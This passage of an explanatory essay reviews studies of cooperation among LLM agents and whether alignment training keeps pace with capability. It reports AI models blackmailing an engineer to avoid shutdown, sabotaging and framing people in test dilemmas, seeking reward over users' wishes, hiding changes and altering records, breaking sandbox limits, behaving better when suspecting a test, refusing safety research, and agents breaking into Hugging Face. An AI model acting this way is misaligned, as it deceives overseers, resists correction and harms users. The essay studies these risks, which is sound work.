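| Models | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Punishing the offender |
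|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 100 → 59 |

Cooperation fell in all five families, but by very different amounts. Claude hardly changed, while Qwen went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating. Claude with reasoning was far more cooperative than DeepSeek-V3 without it, so the developer mattered at least as much as reasoning. Punishment fell in three families and rose slightly in two.

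In a final experiment, GPT-4o and o1 agents played the public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. Contributing could add at most 4,000 points to a group's total. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their partners by contributing less, and the GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less too. A company that chose between the models by their earnings in mixed groups would therefore pick o1, even though all-o1 groups did much worse.

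Li and Shirado suggest that models without reasoning give so readily because alignment training rewards generous answers. They trace the selfishness of reasoning models to techniques that researchers first developed for games such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. This is speculative. The parallel they draw with people is also speculative, because later experiments found little support for the idea that reflection makes people selfish.

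In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round to contribute or keep. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. Each token spent on a reward gave the other agent one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

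Llama-3.3-70B, a model without built-in reasoning, contributed 94 per cent of its tokens, slightly more than people did in the experiment that inspired the study. Three other such models contributed 69 to 74 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, from 27 per cent for o1-mini to 63 per cent for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

The o3-mini results don't fit the study's title very well. The model contributed 46 per cent at the low reasoning setting, 55 per cent at the medium one and 63 per cent at the high one, so it contributed more when it reasoned more. The last figure comes from a single run, though, in which the agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game, so it must have destroyed more than the agents gained by contributing. The models without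 reasoning mostly relied on rewards, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded.

### Selfish instructions and ways to restore cooperation

A model that keeps its points may just be playing well, since in standard game theory, defecting is the best move in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was uncertain and gave them no goal, so it is hard to say which move was right.

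*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by instructing each model to maximise its own points. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When they played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

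The models were told to be selfish, so this result is weak evidence of how they would behave without that instruction. GPT-4o's cooperation may also not have been generosity, because in some cases it worked out which move would earn more and then picked a move at random to remain unpredictable. Part of the decline in cooperation from GPT-4o to newer models may therefore be due to newer models following instructions better.

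Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. In the table, 0 per cent is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 per cent is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Added rule | How it works | All six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
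| None | The game happens once | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with a probability of 80% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, simple | Partners change, but players see a partner's recent moves | 32% | – |
| Reputation, detailed | Players also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved | 23% | – |
| Mediation | Players may let a third party with a published plan move for them | 70% | 100% |
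| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

The prisoner's dilemma they used shows how a contract works. Two cooperators get 2 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Under a contract that requires anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points, the defector in that case gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of nothing. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so neither player gains by defecting. A mediator can achieve much the same. If all players delegate to it, it cooperates for everyone, and if anyone refuses, it defects for those who did delegate.

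In theory, each of the added rules, including both forms of reputation, can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. But reputation worked poorly with the models. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, and more information about a partner's past reduced cooperation further. This differs sharply from theories of human evolution in which people keep one another cooperating through gossip and careful choice of partners.

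The weaker models also did worst under the most effective rules. With mediation, GPT-4o obtained 24 per cent of the possible gain, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash obtained more than 85 per cent. More capable models seem to be better at identifying when cooperation benefits them. The high-scoring students at Warwick showed the same pattern, cooperating more in long games than in short ones. But contracts and mediation work only if someone can enforce them.

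### Refusing to help when help is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a test in which agents have no selfish reason to withhold help. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information out of a hundred, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. An agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. The sender keeps a copy of each piece, so it loses nothing by sending it. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

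The best strategy is to ask for everything one needs, send whatever others ask for and submit each task once it is complete. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17 per cent as many), while the smaller and weaker o3-mini completed 103 (50 per cent). Yadav and colleagues compared the results of eight models with their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was 0.16 and not statistically significant (p = 0.71).

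A group can fail at this because its agents won't share or because they don't manage their tasks properly. To tell these causes apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests, and the agents had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, the agents had to make the requests, and the system answered every one truthfully. If a model does well only when the system answers, the agents can do the work but don't send each other what they need.

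| Model | Normal game | System makes requests | System answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

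Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking. o3 was good at asking but did not share readily. It completed 95 per cent of the possible tasks when the system answered its requests, but in the normal game, o3 agents answered only 60 per cent of requests. Each task needs four pieces. If each request has a 60 per cent chance of an answer, the chance of getting all four at the first attempt is only about 13 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if each has a 95 per cent chance. Agents can ask again, so the real loss is smaller.

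The agents' written reasoning also suggests that o3 was unwilling to cooperate. Each agent had to record its private reasoning in every round, and Yadav and colleagues searched these notes for words about withholding information or bargaining with it. They found such language in 39 per cent of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules did not require agents to trade. Such notes may rationalise a decision instead of causing it, but these match the agents' behaviour.

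The o3-mini result is harder to explain. Automating the requests gave the agents less to do, yet their output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the maximum. Unwillingness to help can't fully account for the drop, because the agents could also withhold information in the normal game, where they answered 95 per cent of requests, compared with 77 per cent when requests were automatic. They also submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks they could have completed, down from 95 per cent, and an agent that fails to submit its own task isn't refusing to help another.

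Perhaps the automatic requests overwhelmed o3-mini. At the start, ten agents with two tasks each need about 72 pieces they don't have, so each agent gets about seven requests a round, and more once several agents hold copies of the same piece. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better under the same conditions. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, even though they came from runs that averaged just 27 tasks. Yadav and colleagues classify o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence fits confusion at least as well. GPT-5-mini's output also halved when the system made the requests, so this version of the game doesn't measure willingness alone.

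They then tried three remedies. Paying an agent a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it sent nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks. Spelling out the best strategy in the prompt raised o3's output by 83 per cent and doubled GPT-5-mini's. The prompt had also displayed a board with every agent's revenue, which might have suggested a competition. Hiding the board, along with the system's announcements and the agents' earlier notes, more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but made Claude Sonnet 4 do worse. It raised o3's output by only 22 per cent, so the board explains little of o3's failure to share.

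### Is there no link, or a negative one?

Yadav and colleagues' correlation of 0.16 comes from only eight models, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment did not find a link between capability and success in cooperating, but it could easily have missed a strong one in either direction. The correlation also uses the total number of tasks completed, which depends on skill as well as willingness. GPT-4.1-mini answered a larger share of requests than o3 did, 77 per cent against 60, but completed far fewer tasks.

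This experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that capability reduces cooperation. Although o3 did worse than o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two most successful models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were also among the more capable.

The best evidence that capability reduces cooperation concerns reasoning, which is only one part of capability. Li and Shirado found that reasoning reduced cooperation in all five model families, and for GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen they could compare the same model with and without reasoning. But they tested this mostly in single decisions with no stated goal. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o3-mini gave more when it reasoned more, and in *CoopEval* the newer models defected whether they reasoned or not. It seems reasonable to conclude that developers can't count on capability to make models cooperate with one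 another, but nobody has shown that a model generally becomes less cooperative as it becomes more capable.

If greater capability strongly reduced cooperation, it would also be hard to explain the break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents evidently cooperated well enough with each other.

### Newer models and a habit of sharing equally

All eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, but they chose models that companies might run in large numbers, which usually aren't the most powerful. Their results look quite different from those of Tewolde and colleagues.

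Six copies of a model start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a probability that the players know. If everyone contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 4 units when the risk is 90 per cent and 36 when it is 10 per cent, so at 10 per cent the whole group does better by accepting the risk.

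Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. By contrast, in the original version of this game, groups of people reached the target half the time at 90 per cent risk and never at 10 per cent. Caution might explain why the models contributed when the risk was low, but it doesn't explain why most of them also contributed when there was no risk and the money was wasted.

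| Model | Units contributed at zero risk | Same, when told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

The second prompt also replaced loaded words such as "disaster", but changing the words alone made little difference. The stated goal caused most of the change, as it probably did in *CoopEval*. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more when the researchers asked them separately, but didn't follow it in the game.

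Contributing an equal share out of habit works when everyone does it, but it leaves the group with no surplus to cover a member who gives less. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Testing only groups of identical models would have missed this weakness.

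In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users choose how selfish their agents should be. They instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either collective or selfish, and had them write strategies for three games and turn each strategy into a program. The programs let them simulate 512 users, who tended to copy the model and instruction of users whose agents earned more. The table shows how much of the possible benefit the population obtained after 2,000 rounds of copying.

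| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a collective disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Using a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, at least four-fifths of the users ended up with selfish agents in every game. Dos Santos and West's model of human cooperation may explain why. In this public goods game, each contribution doubles before everyone shares it, so an agent gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Also, if half of all agents are collective, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of collective agents by chance, but practically no groups of 64 will. All-collective groups do very well, which encourages imitation.

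The simulated agents couldn't communicate, identify one another or agree on contracts, and users could switch models at no cost and had no loyalty to any of them. Real users might not copy selfish settings so readily. But the simulation shows that cooperative models alone may not be enough, because an agent that faithfully serves a selfish user can harm other users' agents, however capable or well trained it is.

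### Teams of agents at work

Companies mostly use groups of agents for ordinary work, where the agents' interests may not conflict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and Namchittai (2026) tested five leading models in 77 situations where several users had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar, a computing budget or a group booking. A single agent acted for all the users in one version, and each user had their own agent in the other.

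In all four settings studied, separate agents that each knew only their own user's wishes achieved worse results for the group than a single agent that knew everyone's. Without a way to communicate, the separate agents failed completely in two of the settings. Letting them exchange messages helped but didn't close the gap. The gap could arise even if the agents weren't selfish, because each had less information than the single agent, and exchanging messages takes time and causes mistakes. Still, the comparison shows that a model that can solve the whole problem alone may fail when several copies of it each have a part.

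Copies of a model can also fail to coordinate because they make similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents choose between two services. They complete all eight jobs if at least six agents choose the first service and at least two choose the second. Agents with the same information tend to make the same choice, so too many of them choose the same service. Giving each agent a different number to base its choice on improved the results, while giving all nine the same number did not. In two of the models, each service's overall share of the choices was about the same under both conditions, so the improvement came from spreading the agents across the services, not from goodwill.

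More worryingly, Srinivasan and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, even when each agent had had alignment training. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists use this term to explain why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, since each can leave it to someone else. The agents in teams made fewer checks and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

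Teams of agents became safer when one agent was responsible for safety or when a coordinator published a safety specification for everyone. Group chats and mutual criticism gave inconsistent results. The successful changes worked by making clear whose job it was to act, without making the agents more intelligent or more generous.

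## Whether training keeps AI behaviour in step with capability

Naming a safety lead changes how a team of agents works. Developers can also try to change the agents themselves by training them for good conduct, much as Belyaev bred foxes for tameness. Good conduct will keep up with capability only if it carries over to situations nobody trained for and training for capability does not undo it.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

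In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas.

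They first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. The table shows how often the model did harm afterwards, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
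| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons for it | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, although they used about a twenty-eighth of the text and resembled the tests much less. In these examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Claude discusses the problem with the user, but it doesn't have to act and has nothing at stake. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude rewrote each draft to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent.

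Training on advice also generalised better. The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, whereas training on similar dilemmas improved scores on those dilemmas but little else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than its successor Opus 4.5.

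Kutasov and colleagues think the original models misbehaved because their safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so in situations that looked nothing like a conversation they fell back on pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. Sonnet 4 did more harm in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of character, and this later training seems to have changed which kind it writes when the character is an AI.

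One result suggests that the change is incomplete. Both the trained models and Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think.

The improvement lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, and behaviour kept improving during it. But the tasks in that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what heavy training for capability would do. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

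OpenAI has reported a similar carry-over from reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the main result on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that anyone can download. The model improved in subject areas outside its training, and prompts asking it to play a harmful character had less effect on it. Results on two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that newer models had less room to improve, or that the training examples weren't good enough for them. If the examples were the problem, developers will have to keep finding better ones as their models become more capable.

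### How a trait can spread without a reward

Training for capability can change conduct for the same reason that selection on the finches' weight and bill depth also lengthened their bills. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how this happens in reinforcement learning and arrived at the Price equation, which George Price had published for biological evolution in 1970:

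```
change in a trait's average level = covariance (reinforcement, trait)
```

Reinforcement is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of an answer. The trait can be anything that one can score by reading the answer, such as flattery. (For traits measured inside the network there is a second term, because training can also change how the model represents them.)

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice arithmetic questions that come with a hint from the user, and it follows the hint half the time. The hints are right 75 per cent of the time and the model's own answers 50 per cent. Training rewards only correct answers, and one step makes correct answers 6 per cent more likely and wrong ones 10 per cent less likely. On average, answers that follow the hint become 0.75 × 1.06 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 1.02 times as likely, and the model's own answers 0.98 times. The share of answers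 that follow the hint rises from 50 to 51 per cent, although nobody rewarded the model for agreeing with users. Over hundreds of steps, this could make the model sycophantic. If the hints were right only a quarter of the time, the same reward would make the model follow them less often.

Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a very small language model, with hints that were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. They measured how far a wrong hint swayed the model, and the equation's estimates closely matched the changes in this measure. The match was to be expected, because the equation follows from the definitions and has to hold if the measurements are good enough. Developers also need the covariance at every step, so they can't use the equation to predict which traits will spread, but they can use it to notice during training that an unrewarded trait is spreading.

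Training for capability can improve or worsen a model's behaviour, depending on the tasks. If honest answers score higher than tricks, the training will make the model more honest.

### Models that aim at the grader

Working out what the scoring procedure, or grader, rewards and supplying it should correlate with reward in almost every task. Researchers call this habit *reward-seeking*. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, for example, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a partly trained model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

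Reward-seeking usually can't be seen in a model's behaviour, because a model that pursues high scores acts the same as one that pursues helpfulness whenever the grader rewards real help. Højmark and colleagues therefore made these goals conflict. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of programming while users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer another. They trained a second copy from the same stage on material with these preferences reversed.

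Reward-seeking is measured by the difference in how often the two copies use the first style. If the copy that believes graders like that style uses it in 80 per cent of its programs, and the other copy uses it in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. Merely reading about a style might make a model use it more, but both copies read about both styles, so this effect should largely cancel out.

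The gap tended to grow from the early to the late stages of training. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, so o3 had not simply become more deferential. The researchers found the same pattern in tests of honesty. In one, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then can't finish its task without it. Whether a late copy kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finished tasks, while the early copy's beliefs about graders made little difference.

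Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat. The gap was 86 points for this model and 33 for the unmodified version.

This is good evidence that training for capability can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from a single training run of an older model, examined before the safety training that normally precedes release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and nobody has yet shown why the results differed.

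Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many kinds of task.

As a simplified example, suppose each kind of task has its own trick that earns full marks, while reward-seeking earns full marks on every kind. Reward-seeking starts 32,768 times rarer than any trick. The training run is long enough for a strategy that always succeeds to double 20 times relative to strategies that fail. A trick gains only while the model is training on that trick's kind of task, so each trick has fewer chances to double when there are more kinds of task.

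| Kinds of task | Doublings of each trick | Doublings of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking at the end, compared with a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 32,768 times rarer |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 32 times rarer |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | Equally common |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 8 times as common |

*Physics of RL* reports the same effect in a toy model. When the tasks were varied enough, reward-seeking became dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start.

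The calculation leaves out an important competitor to reward-seeking, which is honestly trying to do what the user wants. This strategy also works in many kinds of task, and after pretraining on human text and some alignment training it probably starts out far more common than reward-seeking. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes. If graders were always right, selection would favour neither, and whichever was more common at the start would probably stay ahead. But every task in which a trick scores better than honest work favours reward-seeking.

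This also explains why more varied training can improve behaviour in some cases and may worsen it in others. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved behaviour, even when the only additions were longer, more varied background instructions and tools the model didn't need. Varied training reinforces whatever behaviour succeeds across all the tasks, which is good conduct when safety tasks are graded well but may be pleasing the grader when programming tasks are graded badly.

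Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that punishing a model for detected cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also removed some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

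Such a model might also have motives other than getting a high score on the current task. For example, it could seek high scores to keep developers from changing it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several of these similar motives are about as plausible as plain reward-seeking and carry different risks.

Reward-seeking can involve more than one model and extend beyond a single test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

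### Tests that a model recognises

Some measures of behaviour have improved a great deal while capability rose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for how often its models overstepped the limits of a deliberately weakened test environment. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped them in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This suggests that greater capability does not always make models more likely to cross boundaries.

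But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases.

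Suppose a model oversteps in 39 per cent of the scenarios it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies every scenario as real, the measured rate is 39 per cent. If it classifies 92 per cent of them as possible tests, the measured rate falls to 0.08 × 39, or about 3.1 per cent, although its conduct in real use hasn't changed.

Nobody has shown that this is what happened with Mythos 5.2. A model can consider whether it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway, and the institute's 96 per cent comes from a different test. Much of the improvement may well be real, but the score alone can't show whether a model behaves better or just suspects a test more often. The two would be hard to separate even in principle for a reward-seeking model, which behaves well because it expects to be graded.

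One check is to compare the scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't, but this works less well than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model may be suspicious without saying so. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on tools that read a model's internal activity directly.

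After models had improved on the blackmail tests, Anthropic also tested them in simulated deployments that looked more like ordinary work, and found new problems. Agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment is more pessimistic than the one Kutasov and colleagues gave seven months earlier. Both can be right if training on reasons generalizes better than most alignment training, but not as well as developers need.

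*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in an AI company. The study confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in such research. The absence of sabotage is therefore not enough to show that a model cooperates with researchers, because a model that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it.

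### Looking for a link across models

Each of these experiments covers only one or two models. To find out whether more capable models generally behave better, researchers could score many models on capability and conduct and calculate the correlation, as psychologists did with intelligence and agreeableness in people.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues made an early attempt to measure whether AI safety improves with capability. They combined each model's results on many standard tests into a single capability score and correlated it with results on safety tests. Higher capability strongly predicted higher scores on many of the safety tests, including popular ones on ethics and truthfulness, but more capable models did worse on others, such as tests of dangerous knowledge.

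The positive correlations don't show that more capable models behave better. Knowing which answer most people consider ethical is an ability that a swindler can also have. A truthfulness test built on common misconceptions largely measures what a model knows. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and recommended safety tests whose scores don't simply rise with capability.

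*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) examines the kind of mistakes models make as well as the number. An error is systematic if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and at least partly due to inconsistency if its answers vary between attempts. The longer models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but often not on hard ones. These results make it somewhat less likely that a capable model's failures will come from steadily pursuing a wrong goal, and more likely that they will resemble industrial accidents. But the results concern inconsistency's share of the error, not the total amount, so larger models can make fewer mistakes of both kinds while the remaining ones become less consistent.

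Even with a perfect measure of conduct, a correlation between capability and conduct across released models would be hard to interpret. Newer models have usually had more capability training and more alignment training than older ones, so if they behave better, the correlation may only reflect their developers' extra work on both. Models from one company also share data and methods, so twenty of them are not twenty independent cases, just as twenty species of marmoset would be weak evidence about primates in general.

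To separate the causes, a developer could make four versions of one pretrained model, combining a little or a lot of capability training with a little or a lot of alignment training. If more capability training worsened conduct only in the versions with little alignment training, deliberate training would be doing what selection for tameness did for the foxes. If it worsened conduct equally at both levels of alignment training, developers would need more alignment training with every gain in capability to keep conduct from getting worse. The researchers would have to measure conduct in situations that the models don't recognise as tests, and repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The saved copies of o3 cover only half of this design, because they differed in capability training but none had any safety training.
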